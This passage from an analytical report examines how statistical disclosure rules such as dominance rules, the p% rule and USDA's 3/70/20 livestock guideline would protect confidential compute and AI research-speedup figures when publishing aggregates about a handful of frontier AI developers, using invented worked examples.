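| p = 15, q = 10 | B's error on A of 30 units, or 7.5%, with the minimum of 15% | Fail |
| p = 15, q = 10, with B and C pooling | Their error on A of 15 units, or 3.75%, with the minimum of 15% | Fail |

The developers' figures are the same in every row. In the fifth row, B already knows the combined compute of C, D and E to within 10 percent, which is between 270 and 330 units. Subtracting this range from 700 puts A between 370 and 430. If B and C pool their figures, they only need to estimate D and E, which they know have between 135 and 165 units combined. This puts A between 385 and 415.

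The dominance tests cannot detect this change because they do not factor in what the intruder knows. A and B supply 70 percent of the total whether B knows nothing about the smaller firms or has their accounts.

Even when the intruder is well informed, whether a total passes depends on the developers' relative sizes. If each of the five developers had 200 units, R would be 600. An error of 10 percent on R would be 60 units, or 30 percent of any one developer's figure, so the total would pass. The actual total fails because A is large compared with C, D and E combined, and B knows a lot about those three.

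The rule usually requires p to be smaller than q, because otherwise the intruder's estimates would already count as disclosure before the report came out. A q of 10 can go with a p of 15 here because *Magnitude tabular data* applies q only to the smaller contributors. B might know C, D and E to within 10 percent but know much less about A, in which case the published total would disclose A's figure. This could happen in frontier AI, where SpaceXAI, the smallest developer that Epoch AI covers, is also the best documented.

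Merola reverses the condition, requiring p to be larger than q, because publication should not improve an intruder's estimate. Under that stricter requirement, a total can pass only if the firms outside the two largest together have more units than the largest firm. The invented total would fail for any such p and q, since C, D and E together have 300 units and A has 400.

A publisher that is unsure about q can instead calculate how uncertain the intruder must be for the total to pass. The table gives the smallest q at which the total passes, for margins of 15 and 25 percent.

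| Situation | Smallest q, with p = 15 | Smallest q, with p = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All five report and B acts alone | 20 | 33 |
| B and C pool their figures | 40 | 67 |
| E does not report | 24 | 40 |
| B has bought C, and A is the intruder | 45 | 75 |

If q could be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent, a plausible range for frontier developers' compute, the first row does not settle whether the total passes. At the 15 percent margin, the total fails only if B is unusually well informed, but at 25 percent B need only be moderately well informed. If B and C pool their figures and the margin is 25 percent, the total fails across the whole range. The same is true after B buys C.

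Passing the test also does not make a breakdown of the total safe. *Methods for Tabular Data* explains that under these dominance and p% rules, combining two safe cells always produces another safe cell. Splitting a safe cell, however, can produce unsafe ones. If the publisher split the 1,000 units into large training runs and smaller experiments, and only A and B carried out large training runs, each could calculate exactly how much compute the other used for them.

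### Dominance or p%

Daalmans and de Waal report that the p% rule has replaced dominance rules, which statisticians once generally preferred. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, switched to the p% rule for its quarterly census of employment and wages, starting with 2002 data.

A (2,k) rule, which is based on the two largest firms, is very close to a p% rule because both depend on R. The (2,k) rule compares R with the whole total, while the p% rule compares it with the largest firm's figure. *Magnitude tabular data* describes the second comparison as more natural, since the purpose is to prevent a close estimate of that figure.

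The chapter converts a p% rule into a (2,k) dominance rule with the formula k = 100 × 100 / (100 + p). Every total that then passes the (2,k) rule also passes the p% rule, but some totals pass only the p% rule. Suppose the two largest contributions to a total of 110,000 are 52,000 and 50,000. By subtracting its own contribution from the total, the second firm estimates the first firm's at 60,000. This is 15.4 percent too high, so the total passes a 10% rule. The matching dominance rule sets k at 90.9, which limits the two firms' combined contribution to 100,000. They contribute 102,000, so the total fails. *Magnitude tabular data* regards this as overprotection.

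*Methods for Tabular Data* has an example of a (2,85) rule allowing the riskier of two totals. One firm contributes 100 and twenty others contribute 1 each, for a total of 120. The two largest have 84.2 percent, so the total passes. Any of the small firms can subtract its own 1 and estimate the large firm at 119, which is 19 percent too high. Adding a second firm with 100 raises the total to 220 and the two largest firms' share to 90.9 percent, so the total fails, even though the best estimate either large firm can make of the other is 120, which is 20 percent too high.

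The chapter suggests combining the (2,85) rule with a limit of 73.91% on the largest firm, or replacing both with a 35.29% rule. Either change would block more totals. Supporters of simple dominance rules reply that they can choose the protection they need without blocking these additional totals. Some worry most about competitors of similar size and prefer (2,85), while others worry most about one dominant firm and prefer (1,75).

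Wang (2013), in *Comparison of different sensitivity rules in primary cell suppression for tabular data*, rejects the claim that dominance rules are inherently stricter. Either type of rule can block as many totals as the other if the agency changes its parameter, and Wang finds no justification in the literature for fixing k by the formula above. The objection has some merit, because *Methods for Tabular Data* gives two p% rules that correspond to (2,85), with p at 17.65 or 35.29 depending on which rule is meant to be stricter.

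To compare the rules on equal terms, Wang simulated 1,000 totals with four contributors each and adjusted the parameters until every rule blocked 200 of them. The dominance rule (k = 89) and the p% rule (p = 18) blocked many of the same totals. For a single total from a few developers, choosing between these two rules is therefore likely to matter less than choosing the parameters.

### Objections to the p% rule

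Wang also objects that the p% rule's result can depend on something the intruder cannot see. Suppose three firms contribute to a total of 100, and the intruder is the second largest, with 40. It knows only that the largest has between 40 and 60, whether the three figures are 59, 40 and 1 or 41, 40 and 19. In the first case, the upper estimate of 60 is less than 2 percent too high, so the total fails almost any p% rule. In the second, the same estimate is 46 percent too high, and the total passes easily.

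Johan Bring, one of Wang's supervisors, proposed a rule that avoids this. It blocks a total if the range of possible values for the largest firm is narrower than s percent of the total. In both of Wang's cases the range is 20 units wide, so a publisher that sets s at 25 would withhold both totals. For the five developers, B can place A's value between 300 and 700 units, a range equal to 40 percent of the total, so the total passes. In the simulation, this rule tended to block totals with two large contributors, while the p% rule tended to block those with one very large contributor.

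Wang prefers the Statisticon rule unless the agency has strong reasons to think that a figure near the upper estimate is in greater danger. Frontier AI offers such a reason because developers usually have some idea which of their rivals are small. A second-largest firm that knows the third is tiny can tell that the largest has nearly 60 rather than just over 40.

The upper estimate is also not necessarily the intruder's best guess. An intruder who knows only the range of a rival's possible values would more sensibly guess the middle, and Merola works out rules for this case. B knows that A is between 300 and 700, so it would guess 500. That is 25 percent too high, compared with 75 percent for the upper estimate. To make this guess, B only needs to know that A is larger than B, and needs no information about C, D and E.

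With a 15 percent margin, Merola's calculation treats a total as unsafe if the largest firm's share is between 43.5 and 58.8 percent. A's share is 40 percent, so the total narrowly passes. With a 25 percent margin, the unsafe range starts at exactly 40 percent, so the total fails. When the largest firm's share is above the range, the middle guess is too low to be close, but Merola proposes withholding those totals too, because a firm with such a large share is easy to identify. B could not know how good its guess was, so this is weaker evidence of disclosure than an estimate with definite upper and lower limits. The calculation still shows that the 75 percent error under the p% rule overstates how far off B is likely to be.

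The (p,q) rule accounts for intruders who can make better guesses, but Merola and Wang both doubt that it is practical, because an agency can rarely tell how much an intruder knows. Wang adds that agencies seldom use it. The Energy Information Administration uses it for many of its surveys of an industry where a few large companies often supply most of the total. It sets a single secret number for the ratio of q to p, which limits how much a company can use the published total to improve its estimates of competitors. An AI publisher that chose the plain p% rule to avoid estimating q would still be using a q of 100 percent, which assumes that B has no idea how large C, D and E are.

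## Setting thresholds when strict rules would block publication

A strict disclosure rule can block so many figures that the remaining statistics are of little use. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ran into this problem in 2001, when it began publishing the prices that large meatpackers pay for livestock. The law required USDA to publish the data without revealing who had supplied them. The agency's first rule blocked almost a third of the daily cattle and pig reports, and USDA replaced it within five months.

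### A duty to publish

By the 1990s, meatpackers were buying fewer animals in open cash sales and more through private contracts with unpublished prices. USDA relied on voluntary reporting. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 briefing *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act* cites an estimate that this system missed 35 to 40 percent of cattle transactions and 75 percent of pig transactions. Some farmers complained that they could not tell what a fair price was.

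Congress passed the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act in October 1999. Opponents, including some meatpackers, had argued that it could expose confidential company information. Other packers supported a national law, partly because several states were starting to write their own.

The Act applies to large plants, such as those that slaughter at least 125,000 cattle a year. Packers must report their cattle purchases twice a day, and USDA must publish the results within an hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Price Reporting* (2006) counts 116 packers and importers that had to report, far more than the number of frontier AI developers. But a single report may cover one region, one kind of animal and a few hours of trading, so it may include purchases by only one or two companies.

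### The first rule

When mandatory reporting began on 2 April 2001, USDA followed a guideline called 3/60, publishing a figure only if at least three companies had supplied data for that reporting period and none accounted for 60 percent or more of the volume. This combines a minimum count of three with what is essentially a (1,60) dominance rule. USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001), the notice that later changed the guideline, explains that the department applied the 3/60 guideline to every cell of every report because it could not yet predict which companies would be trading at any given time.

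Between 2 April and 14 June, USDA withheld 703 of 2,376 scheduled daily cattle and pig reports, or about 30 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Price Reporting* (2001) gives a broader count for almost the same period, in which USDA withheld 894 of 3,740 daily reports (24 percent) and 46 of 230 weekly ones (20 percent). Many published reports had blank lines. The public got much less information about lambs than it had under the voluntary system.

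The most consequential objection came from within USDA. In May 2001 the department discovered a programming error in its published beef values, and the Secretary of Agriculture appointed a review team led by the chief economist. The team estimated that the error had cost cattle producers $15 million to $25 million in sales, because buyers and sellers use the reports to negotiate. It also found that the confidentiality rule was undermining the law's purpose and recommended a standard based on several days of data instead of one.

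### The three conditions of 3/70/20

USDA's replacement took effect on 20 August 2001. As USDA's *Confidentiality Guidelines for the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Program* sets out, a report must meet three conditions over the most recent 60 days:

- at least three companies supply data at least 50 percent of the time;
- no company supplies more than 70 percent of the report's data;
- no company is the only one supplying data more than 20 percent of the time.

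The 60 days are weekdays, including public holidays, so the window is 12 weeks long. The 50 percent condition replaces the requirement for three companies in every report. The 70 percent limit applies to a company's share over the whole window, so one packer can supply all of an afternoon's data if its 12-week share stays within the limit. The 20 percent limit applies to how often any one company is the sole supplier of data during the window, because a packer that was often the only buyer would be easier to recognise.

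USDA can publish more reports when it applies the thresholds over a 60-day window. Suppose, for example, that three packers buy cattle in a region. Over 60 days, all three buy on 33 days, two buy on 18 days and only one buys on 9 days. Under 3/60, USDA would have to withhold at least the 27 reports with fewer than three buyers. Under 3/70/20, it could publish all 60 if no packer had more than 70 percent of the volume over the window. The other conditions would be met because all three packers supplied data 55 percent of the time and, even if the same packer was the sole buyer on all nine single-buyer days, it was the only source 15 percent of the time.

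On those nine days, however, the published price is one packer's exact price. Only the packer's name remains secret, so the rule works only if readers can't work out which packer it was. USDA therefore continued to withhold both the number and the names of the companies behind each report. It also argued that, for most reports, companies entered and left the data at random and none supplied the majority of it. An outsider would find it hard to tell who had bought cattle on a particular afternoon. But a rival packer that had bought none itself would know that only two of the three packers in the example could have set the price.

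Before the rule took effect, the National Meat Association, which represented meat processors, objected that reports based on one company would leave small and medium-sized packers vulnerable to competitors and would violate the First Amendment. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the American Meat Institute supported the change because producers would get more information.

The Congressional Research Service also recorded a concern that two packers could use the published prices to communicate and fix prices. The risk of collusion through shared data also led to the antitrust case over Agri Stats, which compiles reports for meat processors. The judgment in that case uses similar numbers.

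### How much USDA withheld afterwards

USDA calculated that if it had used 3/70/20 from April to June 2001, it would have withheld at most 47 daily cattle and pig reports (fewer than 2 percent) instead of 703. This estimate applies the new rule to old data, but the Congressional Research Service concluded in a 2019 briefing that the new guideline had eliminated most of the gaps.

Even the looser rule did not let USDA publish data on lambs bought under pricing formulas, because too few companies bought them that way. In 2017 USDA could not publish the formula section of its weekly lamb report at all, and that December it dropped the report. A study that USDA commissioned at the industry's request found that relaxing the guideline further was not feasible. The agency instead published a report that combined formula purchases with cash purchases.

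There was also a dispute about who could use the unpublished data. The Act allows USDA to share them for enforcement, which the department took to mean ongoing investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested reviewing whether staff who monitor the cattle market could see the data routinely, according to the High Plains Journal's *Additional data analysis could enhance monitoring of US cattle market*.

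In 2026 the gaps returned in the cattle reports. Cash purchases had fallen from more than 50 percent of transactions in 2005 to less than 18 percent in 2025, according to a USDA announcement in The Gilmer Mirror, *Following President Trump’s Executive Orders, USDA Updates its Cash Cattle Market Reports* (2026). With fewer trades to report, some regions no longer met the conditions for publication. On 5 August, USDA's afternoon report for Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, *TX/OK/NM Daily Direct Slaughter Cattle* (2026), carried the notice "Information not reported due to confidentiality".

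Martin (2026), in *USDA Launches New Southern Plains Cattle Report*, describes repeated gaps in that report, interruptions in Kansas and many years of limited reporting in Colorado. The gaps distorted a widely used national benchmark, the 5-Area average price, which includes only regions that meet the conditions. From late August, the average mostly reflected sales in Nebraska, Iowa and Minnesota. Southern Plains prices were often similar but sometimes differed by several dollars per hundred pounds.

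USDA kept the thresholds unchanged and enlarged the reporting area. On 26 October it began publishing an additional report that combines data it already collected from Texas, Oklahoma, New Mexico, Kansas and Colorado. USDA still lists the August 2001 notice among the programme's governing documents.

### Three developers under the livestock rule

Suppose only A, B and E from the invented example report their research compute, which is 400, 300 and 50 units. The published total is 750, and A accounts for 53 percent of it. If all three report every time, the total meets every condition of 3/70/20, and it would also have passed the stricter 3/60.

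B can subtract its own 300 and conclude that A has at most 450 units. That is 12.5 percent above A's true figure, so a 15% rule would block the total. The result depends heavily on which small developer joins A and B:

| Third contributor | Total | A's share | B's ceiling on A | Excess over A's 400 | 3/70/20 | 15% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (150) | 850 | 47% | 550 | 37.5% | Pass | Pass |
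| D (100) | 800 | 50% | 500 | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| E (50) | 750 | 53% | 450 | 12.5% | Pass | Fail |

A's share rises only from 47 to 53 percent between the top and bottom rows, while B's error falls by two-thirds. A limit on the largest share mainly protects against outsiders. If no firm has more than 70 percent of a total, an outsider who treats the total as the largest firm's figure overestimates that figure by at least 43 percent. The limit guarantees no protection against B, because it sets no minimum for the third firm's contribution.

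B can probably estimate A's compute more accurately than the 12.5 percent suggests. If B knows that A is the larger of the two, it knows A's compute is between 300 and 450 units, and the middle of that range is about 6 percent too low. If B also knows E's compute to within 15 percent, it can estimate A's to within 7.5 units, or less than 2 percent.

Adding a developer with 10 units would bring the total to 760 and B's error to exactly 15 percent, which is enough to pass. During the dispute over 3/60, some people suggested a similar remedy for livestock, lowering the reporting threshold for cattle plants from 125,000 head slaughtered a year to 50,000. But the extra 10 units protect A only if B has no idea how large the two small developers are. With any useful estimate of their combined 60 units, B could again estimate A's figure to within 15 percent.

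USDA publishes its thresholds, whereas many statistical agencies keep theirs secret. Publishing a 70 percent threshold for this total of 750 would lower an outsider's ceiling for A from 750 to 525. It would not help B, which already knows that A has at most 450.

### What carries over to AI

The 60-day window is designed for frequent reports with changing participants. When the same developers all contribute to an annual total every year, the conditions on how often firms report have no effect, and everyone may know the developers' names. Even with quarterly reports, it would take 15 years to accumulate 60 of them.

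Averaging a firm's share over several reports could also hide a report that reveals the firm's figure. If A supplied 90 percent of the total in one quarter and 60 percent in each of the next three, its average share would be 67.5 percent, which is below a 70 percent limit. But any reader, including an outsider, could use the first quarter's total as an estimate of A's figure and be only about 11 percent too high. A publisher of AI industry totals should therefore test each one separately.

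USDA's slide deck *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline* lists what made the livestock programme suitable for a looser rule. The programme covered many companies, collected quantifiable information and served a wide audience. USDA also considered what decisions people would base on the reports. Research compute is quantifiable, and many people outside the industry would like to know it, but their interest doesn't make up for the small number of companies.

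Combining categories is also less effective for AI. When USDA merged five states, the combined figure could include packers that bought in only some of them. An industry-wide total of research compute already includes every participating developer, so adding the compute they use to serve customers would bring in no new contributors and would make the figure less informative about research.

Voluntary reporting makes the small number of developers a bigger problem. When the livestock law lapsed for about a year from September 2005, USDA asked packers to keep reporting voluntarily. About 90 percent did, which was enough to publish most reports. But if E dropped out of the three-developer total, only A and B would remain, and the publisher would have to withhold the total.

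USDA's method for choosing a threshold is more useful than the threshold it chose. It collected data under a strict rule, counted what the rule blocked, and compared the result with an alternative rule. With thousands of reports, it could judge both rules by their overall effect. A publisher with one annual total can't judge rules this way after seeing the data. If the three-developer total fails a 15% rule, lowering p to 12 makes it pass, but B can still estimate A's compute just as closely. The publisher should choose p before any developer submits a figure, based on the harm a close estimate would do.

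It can still test the rule on public estimates. By Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025, OpenAI has the most capacity and Google DeepMind the second most, while Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together have 161 percent of OpenAI's figure. With p at 15, a total for all five would pass as long as DeepMind could not estimate the other three's combined capacity to within about 9 percent. A total for only OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceXAI would pass only if DeepMind could not estimate SpaceXAI's capacity to within 43 percent, and outsiders know more about SpaceXAI's capacity than about any other developer's. Both totals would pass 3/70/20.

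## Testing averages, medians and repeated releases together

The dominance and p% rules test one total at a time, but a report usually contains several figures about the same firms. An intruder can combine these figures with each other and with the publisher's earlier releases. Two figures that are safe separately may together reveal a firm's value, so the publisher has to test them together.

### Calculating what an intruder can work out

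Each published statistic gives an equation about the firms' figures. For example, a total of 1,000 means the five developers' figures add up to 1,000. Background facts give inequalities, such as that no firm's compute can be below zero. Together these conditions rule out most combinations of figures, and the publisher can calculate the lowest and highest value each firm could still have.

The standard method for this is linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest possible value of one unknown when the equations and inequalities only add the unknowns together or multiply them by fixed numbers. The publisher runs it twice for each firm, once for the lowest value and once for the highest.

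*Magnitude tabular data* calls the result a feasibility interval and gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agency has left four cells of a table blank. By subtracting the published cells from the row and column totals, a reader can work out what the blank cells add up to:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum of blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | w | x | 7 |
| Row 2 | y | z | 3 |
| Sum of blanks | 6 | 4 | 10 |

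The reader can tell that w is at most 6, because w and y add up to 6. Since y and z add up to 3, y is at most 3, so w is at least 3.

The publisher then compares each interval with the margin it wants to protect. *Methods for Tabular Data* lists three problems this can uncover: the two limits are equal, which discloses the value exactly; the limits are too close to each other; or one limit is too close to the true value. The publisher also has to allow for rounding. A mean printed as 1.5 could be anything from 1.45 to 1.55, so it gives two inequalities instead of an equation.

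The same comparison works for a total that the publisher withholds. The invented total of 750 for A, B and E fails a 15% rule, and would have to be at least 760 to pass. If the publisher withholds it, B must not be able to work out from the other published figures that the total is below 760.

An interval that is wide for an outsider may not protect a firm from another contributor. Daalmans and de Waal give an example with two blank cells, each with a single contributor, whose hidden values are 100 and 150. Readers can work out that the cells add up to 250, so an outsider knows only that each figure is between 0 and 250. But either contributor can subtract its own figure from 250 to get the other's exactly.

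The publisher therefore has to repeat the calculation for each possible intruder, treating that intruder's own figure as known. With five developers, there are 20 pairs of intruder and target, plus five intervals for an outsider, which makes 25 intervals. Each interval takes two runs, and all 50 runs take very little computing.

Published figures can establish some facts with certainty even if they leave others open. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, looked for such facts in US census tables on housing. For every block of homes they tested, at least two different sets of households fitted the 621 published counts, so nobody could reconstruct the whole block with certainty. The researchers generated up to 100 such sets and kept only the statements that were true in all of them. For each remaining statement, they used a solver to search for a fitting set in which it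 was false. If none existed, the statement had to be true.

About 40 percent of the blocks contained at least one household that this method could single out by 8 of its 10 recorded characteristics. The researchers used a synthetic file that resembles the real census, so they exposed no actual household. Their results still show that a publisher has to check whether all the possible solutions give the same value for one firm, and can't rely on there being several.

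### How speedups differ from compute

Developers also treat evidence about their speedups as commercially sensitive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Research compute adds up to a meaningful industry total, but speedups do not. B can still recover the sum of the five invented speedups, 7.7, from the mean and subtract its own 1.8, which leaves 5.9 for the other four firms.

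Applying the rules for totals directly to speedups makes this mean look safer than it is. If five speedups all lie between 1.0 and 2.0, none of them can be more than a third of the sum, so every such mean passes a (1,50) rule. The p% rule has a similar problem because it relies only on the other figures not being negative. B can then conclude only that A's speedup is at most 5.9, which is 195 percent above the true value.

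B can lower that limit, because C, D and E probably each have a speedup of at least 1.0. A's speedup would then be at most 5.9 − 3.0 = 2.9. The publisher gets the same answer by applying the p% rule to the gains, which are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. B's upper limit for A's gain is 1.9, which is 90 percent above the actual gain of 1.0.

Speedups can fall below the floor of 1.0, since AI tools can also slow people down. METR measured such a slowdown in a study that wunan's shortform, a LessWrong post, calls the "downlift study". If B could assume only that each speedup was at least 0.8, its upper limit for A would rise from 2.9 to 3.5. The publisher should still test with 1.0, because a rival may well assume that floor and be right.

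### Medians, maxima and standard deviations

The maximum is always one firm's actual figure, and so is the median when the number of firms is odd. In the invented example, the maximum of 2.0 is A's speedup and the median of 1.5 is C's.

*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) rates maxima as high risk and medians as low risk. The guide is for people who check research results from confidential data before release. To approve a median, they check that the number of observations at or below it and the number at or above it both meet a minimum. Three of the five developers are at or below the median of 1.5 and three are at or above it, because C counts in both groups. The median therefore passes a minimum of three, even though it is exactly C's speedup.

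The guide's reasoning is that it is usually hard to tell where a particular person falls in a distribution. This is much easier with five developers who follow each other closely. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) reports that checkers typically prohibit maxima altogether.

Derrick, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of disclosure when reporting commonly used univariate statistics*, compared three common sets of summary statistics and concluded that the median and the two quartiles were the safest. That advice fails when there are only five firms, because the median is the third value and a common way of calculating quartiles picks the second and fourth. The report would therefore print 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the exact speedups of D, C and B.

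Their study also found that publishing a mean with a standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are, is particularly risky for small samples on a coarse scale. Five speedups recorded to one decimal place are such a sample. Suppose the publisher gives the mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.365. B can try every combination of four speedups from 1.0 upwards, and only two fit:

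- 2.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1;
- 1.9, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1.

B would still have to match these values to names, but it already knows that one rival has a speedup of 1.1 and that the fastest has 1.9 or 2.0.

A mean and a median together can be informative even for a larger group. According to wunan's shortform, one AI company reported that its power users estimated their own productivity gain from AI at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. At least half of them answered 2 or less, so the top half must have averaged more than 4.

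### Working out A's speedup from four statistics

Now suppose a report on the five invented developers gives four statistics about their speedups:

- a mean of 1.54;
- a median of 1.5;
- a maximum of 2.0;
- a mean weighted by research compute of 1.75.

Suppose also that B knows each developer's share of research compute, which is 40 percent for A, 30 for B, 15 for C, 10 for D and 5 for E. B subtracts its own speedup from both means. Writing a, c, d and e for the other four speedups, this leaves two equations:

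a + c + d + e = 5.9

0.40a + 0.15c + 0.10d + 0.05e = 1.21

B learns from the maximum that one of the other four developers has a speedup of exactly 2.0. B and that developer are both above the median, so one of the remaining three must have exactly 1.5, and the other two must have 1.5 or less. B can't tell from these two equations which developer has which value, so it has to try all 4 × 3 = 12 cases, each simple enough for linear programming.

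B can deduce that A has the maximum speedup of 2.0. If A did not have the maximum, its speedup would be at most 1.5. The weighted mean would then be highest if C, the next-largest developer, had the maximum, with A at 1.5, D at 1.4 and E at 1.0. That would give a weighted mean of 1.63, which is below the published 1.75.

With A's speedup known, the equations become c + d + e = 3.9 and 3c + 2d + e = 8.2. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2c + d = 4.3. B can then test which of the three developers has the median:

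- If C has 1.5, then D has 1.3 and E has 1.1.
- If D has 1.5, then C has 1.4 and E has 1.0.
- If E has 1.5, then C would need 1.9, which is above the median, so this case is impossible.

Two sets of speedups therefore fit the report:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speedups | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| The only alternative | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A has the same speedup in both sets, so B learns A's figure exactly. In the alternative set, E gets no benefit from AI. If B has any evidence that E does benefit, it can rule out that set and know all five speedups. A ranking of the developers would also let B rule it out, because D is ahead of C only in the alternative set. The judgment in the Agri Stats case bans rankings.

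B can identify A using only rough estimates of compute shares. If the estimates for B, D and E are right, C could have the maximum only if it had at least 39 percent of the compute and A had at most 16 percent, nearly the reverse of their true shares. Public estimates of capacity are uncertain, but an error that large would be surprising.

An outsider with no private figure can also use the same four statistics and compute shares to place A's speedup between 1.85 and 2.0, which gives A's gain to within 15 percent. At the lower end of that range, B has the maximum instead of A.

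### Which statistics do the damage

The next table shows what B can conclude about A's speedup from different combinations of the four statistics, assuming every speedup is at least 1.0.

| Published statistics | Lowest possible value for A | Highest possible value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Weighted mean | 1.0 | 2.28 |
| Mean and median | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean and maximum | 1.0 | 2.0 |
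| Mean, median and maximum | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean and weighted mean | 1.90 | 2.19 |
| All four, rounded to one decimal place | 1.96 | 2.05 |
| All four, as above | 2.0 | 2.0 |

From the mean, median and maximum, B knows that its rivals' speedups include 2.0 and 1.5, but not which rivals have them. A could have 2.0, 1.5 or anything from 1.0 to 1.4. The weighted mean lets B match the speedups to developers because each speedup counts in proportion to the developer's compute, so A's counts eight times as much as E's.

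Publishing both means is dangerous even if the publisher leaves out the median and maximum. The weighted mean is well above the simple one, which is possible only if the largest developers also have high speedups. B knows its own speedup, so it can calculate how much of the difference must come from A. This gives B a lower limit 10 percent below A's true gain and an upper limit 19 percent above it. With a 15 percent margin, the lower limit is too close, which a publisher that checked only the upper limit would miss.

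Even on its own, the weighted mean is riskier than the simple mean because it gives B a tighter upper limit on A's gain. That limit is 27.5 percent too high with the weighted mean and 90 percent too high with the simple mean. A publisher that wants to describe the industry might prefer the weighted mean, since it reflects where most of the research happens, but it also gives the most weight to the developer that rivals are most interested in.

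Rounding all four statistics to one decimal place gives 1.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8, which barely helps. The rounded maximum must still belong to A, which alone places A's speedup between 1.95 and 2.05. The other statistics raise the lower limit to about 1.96. Ritchie also warns that rounding a maximum is unlikely to work, because an unusual value is still unusual after slight blurring.

If the publisher gives only the simple mean, B is again uncertain about A's speedup. B can only tell that it is between 1.0 and 2.9, or between 1.8 and 2.9 if B knows that A is ahead of it. The middle of the wider range, 1.95, happens to be close to A's true speedup, but B cannot know that. If B and C pool their figures, their upper limit for A's speedup is 2.4, which overstates A's true gain by 40 percent.

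The simple mean also protects firms reasonably well if B has some outside knowledge. It passes the prior-posterior rule unless B can estimate the combined gain of C, D and E to within about 17 percent when p is 15, or about 28 percent when p is 25. Outsiders know little about most developers' speedups, so the mean could pass where a compute total from the same firms would fail.

### Subtracting one release from another

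Differencing means subtracting one published aggregate from another to isolate a firm. Ritchie gives the example of a village whose 16 residents earn £49,125 on average. A researcher decides the highest earner is unusual and publishes a second average of £32,400 for the other 15. Subtracting 15 times the second average from 16 times the first gives the highest earner's income, £300,000.

A publisher of AI statistics could do the same when a new developer joins. Suppose the first report gives a total of 950 units for developers A to D. A year later, E joins and supplies its figures for both years, and the publisher restates the first year's total as 1,000 to make the two years comparable. Anyone who kept the original report can subtract 950 from 1,000 to get E's exact figure for the first year, 50 units.

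Both totals pass a minimum count of three and a 15% rule, but their difference is a total with one contributor. The publisher should treat that difference as a cell and apply the same tests to it. Restating the mean speedup would also expose one developer's figure. The mean would fall from 1.65 for four developers to 1.54 for five, and 5 × 1.54 − 4 × 1.65 gives E's speedup of 1.1.

Changing a category can isolate a firm even if the contributors stay the same. *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter on tables of counts, compares two tables of working hours for the same area. In one, 6 men work fewer than 20 hours a week, and in the other, 7 work fewer than 25, so exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours. If a publisher reported the compute used for training runs above one size and later restated it for a higher size, the difference would be the compute used for runs between the two sizes.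 One developer might have carried out all of those runs.

The chapter also shows how an exact mean can reveal other figures that were altered to protect them. In its example, an agency alters the number of people in two groups and in the whole population by up to 2 each, but publishes their exact average ages. An attacker can list the possible true numbers and multiply each by the matching average to get the summed ages. The sums for the two groups must add up to the sum for the whole population, and this is true only if the groups have 8 and 12 people. Similarly, altering a compute total doesn't protect it if the report also gives the exact mean, because the true total is five times the mean.

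### Changes from one year to the next

Differencing doesn't require a restatement. Suppose the same five developers report a year later and their total has risen from 1,000 to 1,200. During the year, A publicly opened a large data centre, and no other developer announced anything similar. Readers will conclude that A accounts for most of the extra 200 units.

In this invented case, compute truly rose by 150 for A, 20 for B, 15 for C, 10 for D and 5 for E. If nobody's compute fell, B can subtract its own 20 from the combined increase of 200 and conclude that A's rose by at most 180, which is 20 percent too high. B's upper limit for A's total compute in the second year is 880, which is 60 percent above the true figure of 550. B can therefore learn more about A's recent investment from the change than about A's overall size from either total.

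B can also use what it knows about normal growth. If it estimates the combined compute of C, D and E at about 300 units and thinks each grew by between 5 and 15 percent, their combined increase was between 15 and 45 units. A's increase was then between 135 and 165 units, within 10 percent of the true figure. If planning documents show that the new data centre supplies 250 units, B also learns that between 54 and 66 percent of that has gone to research.

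The assumption that nobody's compute fell may be wrong, since a developer can move machines from research to serving customers. But B may know enough about the industry to tell whether such a move is likely. The publisher should run its own calculation with the growth limits that a well-informed rival would use.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records, faces the same problem. Its *Updated output checking processes* warns that comparing releases could reveal information, for example when an analysis is repeated at different times. It also acknowledges that checkers cannot consider everything already public or foresee every later release. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) concludes that agencies can manage the risk only if they measure and control how much each release adds to it.

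Testing all the published statistics together is easier for an annual report on a few developers than for a census. The publisher can keep every equation from its earlier reports and add the new ones before each release. It should also add the developers' public statements, which may narrow the range of possible figures even when the statements give no exact numbers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report from August 2026 in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

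If A had made a similar statement, B could have lowered its upper limit for A from 2.9 to 2.0 using only the mean. If an evaluator then published A's exact speedup, the other developers would lose some protection too, because B would know that the speedups of C, D and E added up to 3.9 and that none of them could be above 1.9.

### When developers define speedup differently

The calculations so far assume that all five developers measure the same thing, but their speedups could differ because they define or measure speedup differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition in Anthropic's safety policy, which compares the overall progress of AI capabilities with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Reaching the company's threshold requires progress twice as fast as that rate, and the increase must plausibly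 come from AI rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

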